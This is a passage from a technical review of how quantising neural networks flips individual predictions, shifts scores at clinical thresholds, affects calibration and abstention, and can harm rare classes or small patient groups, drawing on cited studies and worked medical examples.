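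In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted every kind of flip in two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion weights) and Clef (27 billion). Both models choose one option from a fixed list. Q8_0 and Q4_K_M are 8-bit and 4-bit formats for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The table covers 31,275 questions.

| Model and format | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Change in accuracy, in points |
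|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash, Q8_0 | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | 0.00 |
| Clef-flash, FP8 | 374 | 193 | 129 | 52 | −0.20 |
| Clef-flash, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −0.36 |
| Clef-flash, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −0.95 |
| Clef, Q8_0 | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −0.07 |
| Clef, FP8 | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −0.11 |
| Clef, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 |
| Clef, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 |

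The Q4_K_M version of Clef has six fewer right answers than the reference model, but 436 answers got worse. It is more accurate than the FP8 version, although it has almost twice as many flips.

Flips can also be very rare. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an INT8 classifier of blood cells changed 4 of 34,210 predictions. Its developers designed it for quantisation from the start, so the result may not hold for a network converted after ordinary training.

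### Why an answer flips

An answer flips when quantisation shifts the scores far enough to close the score gap and reverse it. In a yes-or-no task, the gap is the difference between the score and the threshold. With several classes, it is the difference between the two highest scores. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the quantised version gives them 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The first diagnosis lost 0.06 and the second gained 0.06, a combined shift of 0.12 that exceeded the original gap of 0.10.

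Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. The total variation between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.06. The answer cannot flip if the gap between the original model's two highest probabilities is more than twice the total variation. This guarantee applies to one input at a time, and a developer has to run both models on that input to use it.

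Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, estimate the chance of a flip instead. They treat the change in the gap as random noise with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ. For a gap m, the chance that the noise is large enough, and in the right direction, is:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.50, the formula gives:

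| Reference score | Gap divided by σ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.52 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.54 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.56 | 3 | 0.1% |

Shewale and colleagues tested this on reward models, which score the answers of other language models so that software can pick the better one. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, 89% to 100% of flips had a gap smaller than 2σ. The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30. It was less accurate for language models that judge answers in words. For one with 3 billion weights, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Developers therefore can't rely on the formula as an upper limit for a new kind of model.

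The number of flips also depends on how many cases are borderline to begin with. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximation for small changes:

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of cases with a gap near zero) × (average change in the gap)

If 1% of patients have a gap below 0.01, the density is 1 per unit of score. An average change of 0.02 then flips about 1% of answers, and a hospital with twice as many borderline patients would have about twice as many flips. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks. One 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, a fairly hard test, but only 3% to 6% on an easier test of everyday physics.

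The approximation assumes that quantisation widens gaps as often as it narrows them. Almeida Felicio found this nearly true for close decisions, with 50.4% of the changes going towards a flip in the median case. Wide gaps may behave differently. *HiFA4* (2026) looked only at questions that a model answered correctly both before and after quantisation, and found that a simple 4-bit method narrowed the gaps noticeably. A smaller disturbance would now be enough to change those answers.

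### Borderline cases and other causes of flips

One objection is that it hardly matters if quantisation changes borderline answers, because they are unstable anyway. Shewale and colleagues partly agree, describing flips as "instability, not damage" and pointing out that nothing is lost by changing an answer the model was guessing at.

The objection can be tested by counting the flips that occur without quantisation. Blagojevich and Sunderland did this on 2,400 decisions, running the models on one machine with three software packages (llama.cpp, vLLM and Transformers).

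| What changed | Flips, Clef-flash | Flips, Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Switch from Transformers to llama.cpp or vLLM, BF16 | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch of 8 inputs instead of 1 in Transformers, BF16 | 8 | 15 |
| Different code for one type of layer in Transformers, BF16 | 10 | 14 |
| Quantisation to Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
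| Quantisation to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| Quantisation to Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| Quantisation to NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

The objection is reasonable for Q8_0, which caused only slightly more flips than the largest other source, but not for the 4-bit versions, which caused about four to seven times as many. The largest other source was also a restart of a quantised model. With BF16 weights, no other change flipped more than 16 decisions.

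These small effects arise because floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, which changes with the batch or the program. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured 32,640 next-token choices by a small language model at FP16, both one sequence at a time and in batches of 32. Changing the batch size flipped 62 choices, all with a gap below 0.05. In a separate comparison of formats, FP32 had no flips. A borderline answer from an FP32 model on a fixed system can therefore be perfectly repeatable.

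Changing hardware while quantising can have a much larger effect. Kasa and colleagues moved text classifiers from FP32 on a GPU to INT8 on a CPU. About 0.3% of labels changed for BERT-based classifiers with a standard classification layer. For classifiers that compare how likely the text is under each label, 5.6% changed on average, and 39% changed in the worst case.

They also found that dynamic quantisation can cause flips when it sets one activation scale for a whole batch, because one text in the batch can then change the rounding of another. In batches of 256, this changed up to about 3.7% of labels in the more sensitive classifiers. If a hospital server worked this way, a patient's result could depend on which other patients' scans it processed at the same time. Fixing the scale in advance removes the problem.

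Retraining also changes individual answers while average accuracy stays about the same. Almeida Felicio notes that researchers study these changes as "churn" and "negative flips". Retraining may well flip more answers than 8-bit quantisation does, but that is a weak reason to skip testing a quantised model, since a developer would normally validate a retrained model again.

Cases that score close to the threshold can be clinically important. A small or faint tumour may score there because it is hard to see, and missing it can have serious consequences. Corrected answers for other patients do not help the 150 patients in the first table whose right answer became wrong, and gains and losses may not balance for every disease or patient group.

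### Scores at an operating threshold

Gains and losses cancel only if quantisation raises scores about as often as it lowers them, so they don't cancel under a systematic shift, which moves every score in the same direction. Suppose that software reports a finding when a patient's score is above 0.50. Scores are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 0.60 for patients with the disease, a mean of 0.35 for those without it, and a standard deviation of 0.10 for both. Of 10,000 people screened, 100 have the disease.

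| | Reference model | All scores 0.02 lower | All scores 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Cases found | 84 | 79 | 69 |
| False alarms | 661 | 441 | 225 |
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 95.4% | 97.4% |

AUROC stays the same because the order of the patients doesn't change. With a shift of 0.05, the software misses 15 more patients, yet its accuracy rises by 4 points because it raises fewer false alarms. A developer who checked only accuracy and AUROC would conclude that quantisation had improved the model.

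The threshold is vulnerable to quantisation because developers choose it from the reference model's scores. For example, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) sets its classifiers' thresholds at the 20th percentile of the scores of positive validation images, which gives a sensitivity of 80% on those images. If quantisation lowers the scores, more than 20% of positive images fall below the old threshold.

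If every score shifts by the same amount, moving the threshold can correct the error. Varshney (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. A uniform shift left the AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when Varshney weakened the signal relative to the noise. To tell the two problems apart, Varshney recommends plotting the quantised scores against the reference scores and fitting a line. If the points lie close to a line with a slope of 1 that misses the origin, the scores have shifted.

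*Performance Analysis of Post-Training Quantization for CNN-based Conjunctival Pallor Anemia Detection* (Cruz Romero and Lugo Beauchamp, 2025) shows how much a fixed threshold can matter. The study used photographs of the inner eyelids of children in Ghana, because pale inner eyelids can be a sign of anaemia.

| Format | AUROC | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.966 | 95.0% | 93.1% |
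| FP16 | 0.965 | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| INT8 | 0.901 | 75.2% | 71.3% |
| INT4 | 0.639 | 1.0% | 43.1% |

At INT8, AUROC still looks reasonable, but the model misses about one anaemic child in four instead of one in twenty. At INT4, it still ranks children better than chance but detects almost none of those with anaemia. Because AUROC fell, a shift in the scores cannot be the whole explanation. The dataset had only 710 images. The INT8 file was also slightly larger than the FP32 file and took almost twice as long to run, so something may have gone wrong in the conversion. For these reasons, the result is more useful as an illustration of threshold failure than as an estimate of INT8's usual effect.

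This kind of failure also occurs without quantisation. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tested a classifier of brain CT slices at several levels of added noise. One version gave every slice a score below 0.5, so its specificity was 100% and its sensitivity was zero.

### Coarse scores

Quantising the last layer limits the scores a model can give. If the final probabilities are 4-bit numbers between 0 and 1, the possible values are 0.067 apart. Every threshold between 0.467 and 0.533 then flags the same patients. A developer who wants a sensitivity of 90% may have to choose between, say, 86% and 93%.

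With 8-bit probabilities, the step between adjacent values is 0.004. But many networks first compute a raw score and then convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function. If the raw scores range from −10 to 10, an 8-bit step is 0.078. Near a probability of 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, one such step changes the probability by about 0.02. Near 0.01, it changes the probability by less than 0.001.

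Coarse scores also produce exact ties. In the BF16 language models that Almeida Felicio tested, the raw scores came in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, and the top two options tied exactly in a median of 1.16% of decisions. The software then breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list. Keeping the last layer in floating point avoids most of these ties and takes little extra memory. Blagojevich and Sunderland kept the last layer at BF16 in every quantised version.

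### Confidence calibration

Clinicians may read a model's score as a probability. A model has good confidence calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Confidence calibration is unrelated to range calibration.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer groups answers by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If a model reports 90% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, that group's error is 0.10.

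Blagojevich and Sunderland expected quantisation to damage calibration before accuracy, but their results did not support this. Clef's ECE improved at NVFP4, from 0.0252 to 0.0235, while its accuracy fell by 0.65 points. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities for each answer, worsened from 0.2344 to 0.2443. ECE compares only group averages, so it can improve while individual predictions get worse.

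A good ECE means little in extreme cases, since a model that is right 1% of the time and reports 1% confidence has an ECE of zero. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found the largest improvements in ECE in models whose accuracy and confidence had both collapsed.

They also measured confidence on questions that a language model answered correctly before compression and wrongly afterwards. They first adjusted the confidence values to match how often the model was right. Under mild to moderate compression, including 4-bit quantisation, the median confidence in these newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6. A rule that sent answers below 0.4 to a doctor would miss at least half of these errors. Confidence fell to nearly zero with 2-bit GPTQ and AWQ but stayed around 0.4 with another 2-bit method, so users cannot rely on low confidence to reveal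 a badly damaged model.

### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

Some systems abstain when confidence is low and pass the case to a person. Others have an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model. Both usually compare a score with a fixed limit, so a shift in scores affects them too.

Suppose a system abstains below a confidence of 0.70, and quantisation raises one patient's score from 0.68 to 0.71. The model's preferred diagnosis does not change, so a count of flips would not include this patient, but the system now issues the diagnosis without human review. Kasa and colleagues found that scores can move a lot even when labels hardly change. With BF16, a change in batch shape alone moved one probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points.

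If static quantisation clips unusually large activations, detectors that rely on them to identify unfamiliar scans could also become less sensitive than they were at full precision.

Blagojevich and Sunderland tested detection directly on a set of user requests, some of which fell outside the model's 150 known categories. The share of these outside requests that the model recognised as such fell by 0.66 percentage points in the FP8 version of Clef-flash, while accuracy on the known categories held steady. The 4-bit versions flipped 2.0% to 2.6% of the outside requests, compared with 0.2% of requests in the known categories. The flips went in both directions, so the recognition rate did not fall measurably.

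Confidence scores can still help catch flips. In Clef-flash, the reference model's confidence was below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, which included all the Q8_0 flips and 86% of the NVFP4 flips. A system could therefore run the quantised model first and send uncertain cases to the reference model. On the public tests, sending 17% to 18% of cases raised agreement with the reference model to 99.5% to 99.7%. On the two researchers' private data, a similar result required sending 26% to 30%.

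A hospital server may have room for both models, but a wearable monitor would have to send the uncertain cases elsewhere. Checking only the uncertain cases would also miss some flips. The NVFP4 version of Clef changed 28 of the 19,233 answers on which the reference model was at least 90% confident, while neither 8-bit version changed any.

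## Rare findings, unusual inputs and small patient groups

Flips and shifted scores need not fall evenly on all patients. A quantised model can keep its average accuracy while it misses more cases of one disease or does worse for one group of people. Papers on quantisation often run three separate problems together:

| | What is unusual | Example | How quantisation can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
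| Rare class | Few patients have the finding | A disease with 50 cases in 10,000 patients | A large loss of detections hardly moves the average |
| Input outside the calibrated range | Activations exceed those in the calibration set | A scan with a metal implant | Static ranges clip the activations |
| Under-represented group | The training data contain few such patients | Patients from a small ethnic group | Rounding errors can raise the group's loss more than the average loss |

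One patient can have all three problems, but they often occur separately. A scan with an implant can show a very common disease, and a rare disease can produce ordinary activations. A group that was small in the training data can make up most of the patients at a particular hospital, and the harm would then show up in that hospital's average.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) set the activation ranges of an INT8 image classifier from 100 training images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the calibration set lacked at least 900 of them. Average accuracy still fell by only 0.22 percentage points.

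### How an average hides a loss

Overall accuracy weights each class by how common it is. A change in one class therefore moves it by:

change in accuracy = share of patients in the class × change in the class's sensitivity

Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and quantisation reduces the number of cases a model detects from 45 to 33. Sensitivity drops from 90% to 66%, but accuracy drops by only 12 in 10,000, or 0.12 percentage points. If the quantised model also produces 12 fewer false positives among the other 9,950 patients, accuracy doesn't change.

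Even the fall of 0.12 points would be easy to dismiss as chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.17 points with 290 flips in 10,000 patients, as in the earlier example.

Giving every class equal weight, as macro-F1 does, helps reveal a loss in one class only when there are few classes. A 24-point loss in one class lowers the average by 4.8 points if there are five classes, but by only 0.2 points if there are 120.

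A plant-disease classifier with 120 classes shows how this looks in practice. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, compared a large reference network with a compact INT8 one on 16,363 test images. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points, from 98.51% to 98.46%, or eight extra errors. The change in F1 depended heavily on how many training images a class had:

| Training images in the class | Number of classes | Average change in F1, in points |
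|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 17 | −2.56 |
| 100–199 | 12 | −2.78 |
| 200–499 | 38 | −0.06 |
| 500–999 | 30 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 or more | 23 | +0.21 |

Quantisation probably caused very little of this. The compact network has a different design from the reference network and was trained separately. When Ahmed and Abbas converted the compact network to INT8, it made one more error and its macro-F1 changed by −0.02 points (95% interval −0.10 to +0.02). The example therefore shows that an average can hide losses in small classes, but it is not evidence that INT8 causes them.

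The figures for single classes are also unstable. F1 fell most for diseased banana fruit, from 0.78 to 0.60, but the test set contained only 11 such images.

### A metal implant missing from the calibration set

Saturation, the clipping of activations at the end of the range, could affect the result for a single patient. Suppose a network used to detect bleeding on head CT was trained on data that included patients with metal implants but calibrated only on patients without them.

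The metal itself may cause no trouble at the input. If the software applies a window from 0 to 80 HU, metal and dense bone both enter the network as 80. But metal also throws bright and dark streaks across the tissue around it, and a bright streak can look like blood. Suppose the network has learned to allow for this. One channel, a, responds to bright patches and another, m, responds to streaks. The raw score for bleeding is:

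score = a − 0.2m − 1

The activations of this layer ran from 0 to 6 in the calibration set, so the developer fixed that range. The patient with the implant has no bleeding, but the scan produces a = 4 and m = 20.

| | Value of m that the network uses | Raw score | Probability of bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| INT8, static range 0 to 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| INT8, dynamic range 0 to 20 | 20 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

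At an operating threshold of 0.50, the static version gives a high-confidence false positive for a bleed. If the clipped channel had counted in favour of bleeding instead, the same clipping could have hidden a real bleed.

Saturation can be harmless. Clipping an activation from 20 to 6 does not change the model's answer if 6 is already large enough to determine it. The effect also depends on whether the training data contained implants. If they did not, the reference model never learned how to handle m = 20, so its own answer may be wrong, and clipping could make it better or worse. The harm is clearest when the model learned to handle implants but the calibration set contained none.

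The dynamic range avoids the clipping but increases the step in this layer from 0.024 to 0.078, so a small activation of 0.03 elsewhere in the same scan rounds to zero. Weight-only quantisation avoids both problems.

Adding a scan with an implant to the calibration set doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the set has 100 scans of 512 × 512 × 100 voxels and a layer produces one value per voxel, or 2.6 billion values in total. A range that covers 99.99% of them leaves out the largest 262,000. If streaks from the implant fill 50,000 voxels of the one scan that has it, the percentile method can leave them all outside the range. The minimum-maximum method would include them, but its quantisation step would be coarser.

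Ahmed and Abbas compared dynamic and static ranges on ordinary plant images. On 16,368 validation images, the dynamic version of their network changed 10 decisions. Two static versions, calibrated with 1,440 and 2,880 images, changed 49 and 51, so doubling the calibration set made little difference. These results favour dynamic ranges for that network, although the counts don't separate changes caused by clipping from those caused by rounding.

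Hooker and colleagues tested compressed networks on damaged images, but pruning was the only compression method in these tests. After they removed 90% of the weights, accuracy on images with impulse noise (random black and white dots) fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, while accuracy on brightened images fell from 69.5% to 64.1%. Pruning at that level also lowers accuracy on clean images by four percentage points. These results provide little evidence of how an INT8 network would cope with noise or with an implant.

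### The first count of affected classes

Much of the concern about uneven effects comes from the same paper, revised in 2021. For each setting, the researchers trained 30 networks from different random starting points. They compared the compressed and uncompressed networks class by class, after subtracting each network's overall accuracy. They considered a class affected if a t-test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 networks changed after compression.

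| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Affected classes out of 1,000 | Changed images out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 76.68% | – | – |
| FP16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| INT8, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| INT8, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The count of 119 classes needs to be corrected for chance, because testing 1,000 classes at a 5% significance level would flag about 50 even if compression affected none of them. If the tests were independent, that number would usually vary by about 7 either way, so the FP16 count of 58 is close to what chance alone would produce.

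FP16 is a fairly good noise floor here because it changes the weights very little. It is also compared with the same FP32 networks as the INT8 versions, so an odd result in those networks would affect every comparison. The most common answer changed for 2,019 images under FP16, which also suggests that the differences come from training. Converting the same 30 networks to FP16 should have changed that answer for almost no images. The paper describes a separately trained set of networks for each method, which would explain the changes.

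But FP16 gives only one measurement of the noise, and the classes are not independent, because an image that moves out of one class usually moves into a similar one. The true noise floor could therefore be somewhat above or below 58. Subtracting 58 leaves about 60 classes for fixed-point INT8 and 85 for dynamic-range INT8, so the class-level effect of INT8 seems real but modest, and far smaller than that of heavy pruning. The image-level effect is barely visible, with only 74 more changed images for fixed-point INT8 than for FP16.

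A paired comparison would have been more sensitive. PTQ starts from a finished network, so researchers can compare each network with its own quantised version, which removes the randomness of training from the comparison.

The paper shows that compression affects some classes more than others. It doesn't show that INT8 harms rare classes in particular, because ImageNet's classes are roughly similar in size and each has 50 test images.

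In a follow-up study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) did look at small groups. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using a training set in which only 0.85% of the images showed blond men. After they pruned 95% of the weights, the rate at which the networks wrongly called men blond rose by about half, from 0.93% to roughly 1.4%. For women, the rate rose by 6% of its original value. The INT8 versions lost 0.08 points of overall accuracy, but the breakdown by sex and age covers only the pruned networks. Later papers that cite this study as evidence of bias from quantisation are therefore citing results for pruning.

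### Why a small group can lose more

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Unfairness in Network Quantization*, explain uneven losses by applying the Taylor expansion from earlier to each group separately. If no weight moves by more than half a step, the argument gives an upper limit of this form for group a:

ΔLₐ ≤ (s√n / 2) × |gₐ| + (s²n / 8) × trace(Hₐ)

Here n is the number of weights, |gₐ| is the length of the group's gradient and trace(Hₐ) is the total curvature of its loss. The limit leaves out higher-order terms. The same rounding errors can increase the loss more for a group with a longer gradient or more curvature.

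Training brings only the average gradient close to zero. Suppose group A supplies 95% of the training data and group B supplies 5%. Then:

0.95 g_A + 0.05 g_B = 0, so g_B = −19 g_A

The small group's gradient is 19 times as long and points the opposite way. This should worry a developer because, to first order, if rounding lowers A's loss by 0.01, it raises B's loss by 0.19 and leaves the average unchanged.

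Rounding could just as easily move the weights the other way, which would help the small group and harm the large one. The gradient term therefore makes results for small groups less predictable after quantisation, but no worse on average. Curvature, by contrast, raises the loss near a minimum whichever way the weights move. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on a group's curvature that is looser for smaller groups, and in their measurements the smaller groups had more curvature.

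The formula can't predict the size of the damage, because the limit it gives is usually far above any real loss. For a network with 25 million weights and a step of 0.01, it multiplies the gradient by 25 and the curvature by about 310. The formula is more useful for deciding which groups to check.

To test the account, the team trained ResNet50 to classify face photographs from the UTKFace collection under five ethnic labels. The training set had 8,108 images labelled White and 1,351 labelled Others. They quantised only the weights and measured unfairness as the largest difference between groups in how much the loss rose, multiplied by 100.

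| Training data and method | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, PTQ | 2.4 | 3.6 | 18.8 |
| UTKFace, QAT | 3.3 | 6.0 | 25.4 |
| UTKFace with added images to balance the groups, PTQ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten equally common kinds of object), PTQ | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The gap widens most at 4 bits and hardly at all on CIFAR-10, which is balanced. CIFAR-10 is also a different task, but the team made an unbalanced version of it, in which the largest classes had 16 times as many images as the smallest. The small classes then tended to lose accuracy faster, which is better evidence that imbalance itself matters than the comparison between different tasks.

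Balancing the groups with rotated, enlarged and mirrored copies of their images worked well, but it also changed the full-precision reference model, whose accuracy for the Others group rose from 42% to 82% in the QAT experiments. A hospital that downloads a finished model can't use this method.

Bellam and Kim (2025), in *Explaining How Quantization Disparately Skews a Model*, studied the same face collection with a smaller network, ResNet18, using weights of 16, 8, 4 and 2 bits, and traced the damage through the network. As precision fell, the raw scores for each image moved closer together, which made the probabilities less decisive. The Others group started with the smallest gaps between its scores and suffered the most.

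Group size was not the only cause of poor accuracy. When Bellam and Kim trained on nearly equal numbers from each group, the network learned all five equally well on the training images but still did poorly on new images labelled Others. That label covers people of varied backgrounds, so its images may be harder to classify as one group.

Liu and colleagues found that QAT widened the gaps between groups more than PTQ did, while Bellam and Kim found that QAT narrowed them. Each result could be right for its own setting, because the two teams used different networks and training recipes. They also used different measures. Liu and colleagues compared the rise in each group's loss, and Bellam and Kim compared the groups' accuracy.

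A larger limitation of both face studies for medicine is that the network has to predict ethnicity itself, so a small ethnic group is also a rare class. In a clinic, a patient's ethnic group is separate from the diagnosis, so these experiments can't show whether quantisation would make a network miss more pneumonia in a small ethnic group.

Imbalance between classes raises a similar problem. *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (Chen, Yeh and Yang, 2026) examines 4-bit networks trained on "long-tailed" data, in which a few classes have most of the images. The networks gave much higher probabilities to common classes than to rare ones, as networks often do even before quantisation. The paper's method adjusts the scores and gives small classes more weight during training, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it either.

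### Skin images

Medical images allow a test in which the patient group and the diagnosis are separate. *FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026) used two collections. Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, labelled by skin type. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions in nine categories, grouped by the patient's sex (female, male or unknown). The table shows results for plain PTQ of the weights, with a separate scale for each channel. Each cell gives the average accuracy, followed by the accuracy for the worst-served group and the gap between groups.

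| Collection and network | FP32 | INT8 | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, DeiT-Tiny | 81.3 / 81.0 / 0.8 | 81.3 / 81.0 / 0.7 | 81.4 / 79.1 / 5.7 |
| ISIC 2019, TinyViT | 84.8 / 82.9 / 4.4 | 84.6 / 82.5 / 4.8 | 53.3 / 47.6 / 9.1 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet50 | 76.8 / 75.8 / 2.7 | 76.4 / 75.9 / 1.3 | 57.8 / 51.9 / 13.9 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, DeiT-Tiny | 53.0 / 47.0 / 12.1 | 53.0 / 47.0 / 12.0 | 45.5 / 40.2 / 10.6 |
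| Fitzpatrick17k, TinyViT | 56.3 / 50.0 / 12.6 | 55.5 / 49.5 / 12.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, ResNet18 | 50.6 / 44.1 / 12.9 | 50.5 / 44.0 / 13.0 | 23.4 / 19.0 / 8.9 |

At INT8, neither the average result nor the worst group's result changes by more than 0.8 points. This is reassuring for INT8 weights, but the test kept activations in floating point, so it could not show any activation clipping.

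When DeiT-Tiny is quantised to 4 bits on ISIC 2019, its overall accuracy rises by 0.1 points, but accuracy for the worst-served group falls by 1.9 points. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups implies that accuracy for the best-served group went from about 81.8% to 84.8%, so one group's gain offset another's loss in the average. However, "unknown sex" counts as one of the groups, and if it has few test images, a few changed predictions could produce much of the gap. Woergaard and Selvan give no margin of error for this result, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

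Most of the other 4-bit networks failed so badly that any test would have caught them. On Fitzpatrick17k, the accuracy gap between groups narrows in all three networks because every group gets worse and the better-served groups lose more. The 4-bit TinyViT has the smallest gap of any network on this collection, 1.9 points, but is correct only 3% of the time. A developer who reported only the gap could present it as the fairest network.

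Woergaard and Selvan's method estimates how much each patient group depends on each channel of the network. It uses the highest estimate for any group as the channel's importance and gives the most important channels more bits. The network then trains for ten more epochs (passes through the training data). For TinyViT on ISIC 2019, a version averaging 4.13 bits per weight reached 82.7% accuracy overall and 81.1% for the worst group. For DeiT-Tiny, the comparable version reached 79.3% for the worst group, hardly better than the 79.1% from plain 4-bit PTQ.

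The extra training makes it hard to tell how much the choice of bit widths contributed. ResNet50 was about 5 to 8 points more accurate than its FP32 reference, which lower precision can't explain.

### Evidence that points the other way

In a 2026 study, Wu and colleagues found that compressed language models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on common facts than on rare ones, though they had expected rare knowledge to disappear first. They asked three models of 8 to 9 billion weights about 14,000 facts from the PopQA collection, and split the questions into three equal groups by how many people read the relevant Wikipedia page.

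Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 50% to 45% on common facts and from 15% to 14% on rare ones. The relative drop is larger for common facts (10%, against about 7% for rare ones), but the model is still much more accurate on common facts.

With 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant (another method for quantising weights), the differences were small, and the share of accuracy each group kept was within 5.3 points of the share kept for all questions. The pattern was stronger under pruning. Across all the compression settings, the rare third kept a larger share of its accuracy than the common third in 104 of 105 cases, but in only 82 of 105 on a second collection of questions.

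Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because the share of its original score that a group keeps includes wrong answers that became right. In the illustration, if compression corrects 1% of the wrong answers, the score rises by 1% of its original value for common facts but by almost 6% for rare ones. Arithmetic can't explain the whole effect, since rare facts on PopQA also tended to lose the smallest share of their right answers. Perhaps the few rare facts that a model gets right are often easy to guess, such as a person's country from their name.

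Individual answers changed far more than the totals show. Under mild compression, including 4-bit GPTQ, 22% to 35% of previously correct answers became wrong.

Wu and colleagues also measured whether compression changed the models' preference for stereotyped answers, such as linking a job to men. With 3-bit OmniQuant, this preference rose by about 6 points for sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 for those with female pronouns, and the overall change was close to zero. On a second test of bias, overall changes across the compression methods ranged from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 4. Quantisation can therefore increase or reduce bias, and the overall score can stay nearly the same even when bias changes for particular groups.

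Guo, Jia and colleagues, in *FairQuantize* (2024), used quantisation to improve fairness. They identified weights that mattered a lot to the better-served group and little to the worse-served one, rounded those to powers of two, and retrained the rest. On Fitzpatrick17k, with 20% of the weights quantised, their measure of the difference in error rates between light and dark skin fell from 0.182 to 0.135, and the average F1 score rose from 0.510 to 0.524.

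This result doesn't carry over to ordinary PTQ, which rounds every weight without regard to groups. Much of the benefit also came from retraining. Without it, precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) typically fell as the groups became more equal, and the method made the model fairer mainly by making its answers worse for the group it served best.

*FairQuantize* also shows that guessing which group is at risk can be unreliable. The F1 score was lower for patients with light skin (0.473) than for those with dark skin (0.546), even though the dataset contains more images of light skin.

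### What would reconcile the findings

Findings conflict partly because studies quantise networks to different degrees and use different measures. Most differences between patient groups are small at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the gaps can widen while a network still works, then narrow once it fails for all groups.

Differences between the tasks might also explain why accuracy fell for rare classes in the face and object experiments but held up for rare facts in the language models. A classifier has to choose between rare and common diseases, so a small disturbance can shift a doubtful case towards the common disease. A question about an obscure person doesn't involve a similar choice between a rare answer and a common one.

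Most of the results would fit a simpler explanation, that quantisation flips predictions with small score gaps regardless of who the patients are. Small groups and rare diseases often have small gaps because the model learned less about them. If a large group had the smaller gaps, it would lose more accuracy.

Researchers could test this by quantising one trained model and comparing rare and common cases that had the same score gap before quantisation. They would run the comparison once with only the weights quantised and once with the activations also quantised using static ranges, counting changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. The hardest requirement may be getting enough patients with each rare finding.

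If rare cases flip no more often than common cases with the same gap, a developer could identify most of the patients at risk from the reference model's scores alone. If they flip more often, the developer also has to test each finding and each group directly. If they flip more often only with static activation ranges, the cause is probably clipping, which a wider range or a better calibration set might fix.

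## Measured effects in medical imaging and physiological signals

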